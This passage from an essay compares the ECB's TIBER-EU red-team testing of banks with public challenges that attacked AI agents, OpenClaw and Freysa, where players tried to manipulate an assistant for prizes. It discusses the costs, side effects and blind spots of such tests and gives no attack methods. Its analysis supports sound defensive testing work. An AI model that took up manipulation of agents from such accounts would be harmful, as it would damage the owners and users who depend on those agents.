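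Testers also have to leave some methods out. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers are free of the moral, ethical and legal limits that testers work under. Banks can make up for what testers don't know by giving them information that a criminal might have stolen. There is no similar substitute for bribery or threats, because testers would have to commit the crime to find out whether an employee would give in.

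More realistic stakes can harm people outside the test. The ECB warns that attacks on live systems may crash them or expose data, and requires the bank being tested to manage those risks throughout. In the OpenClaw challenge, Google suspended the assistant's account because of the volume of incoming mail, and the attempts cost $500 in model use. Freysa's players supplied much of the prize, so the winner's gain came largely from the other players' losses. Organisers who fund prizes this way may have to consider gambling law as well as computer security.

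Tests based on past attackers have a different weakness, because they leave out methods that nobody has used yet. TIBER-EU allows at most one of the three selected scenarios to be a "scenario-X", which can use methods that nobody has yet seen. That limit may suit banks' older systems, whose attackers have a long history. But criminals have been attacking AI agents for only a short time, and the public record underrepresents skilled attacks. Testers who imitated that record would repeat its omissions, so an agent's owner has good reason to devote more of the scenarios to attacks that have not happened yet.
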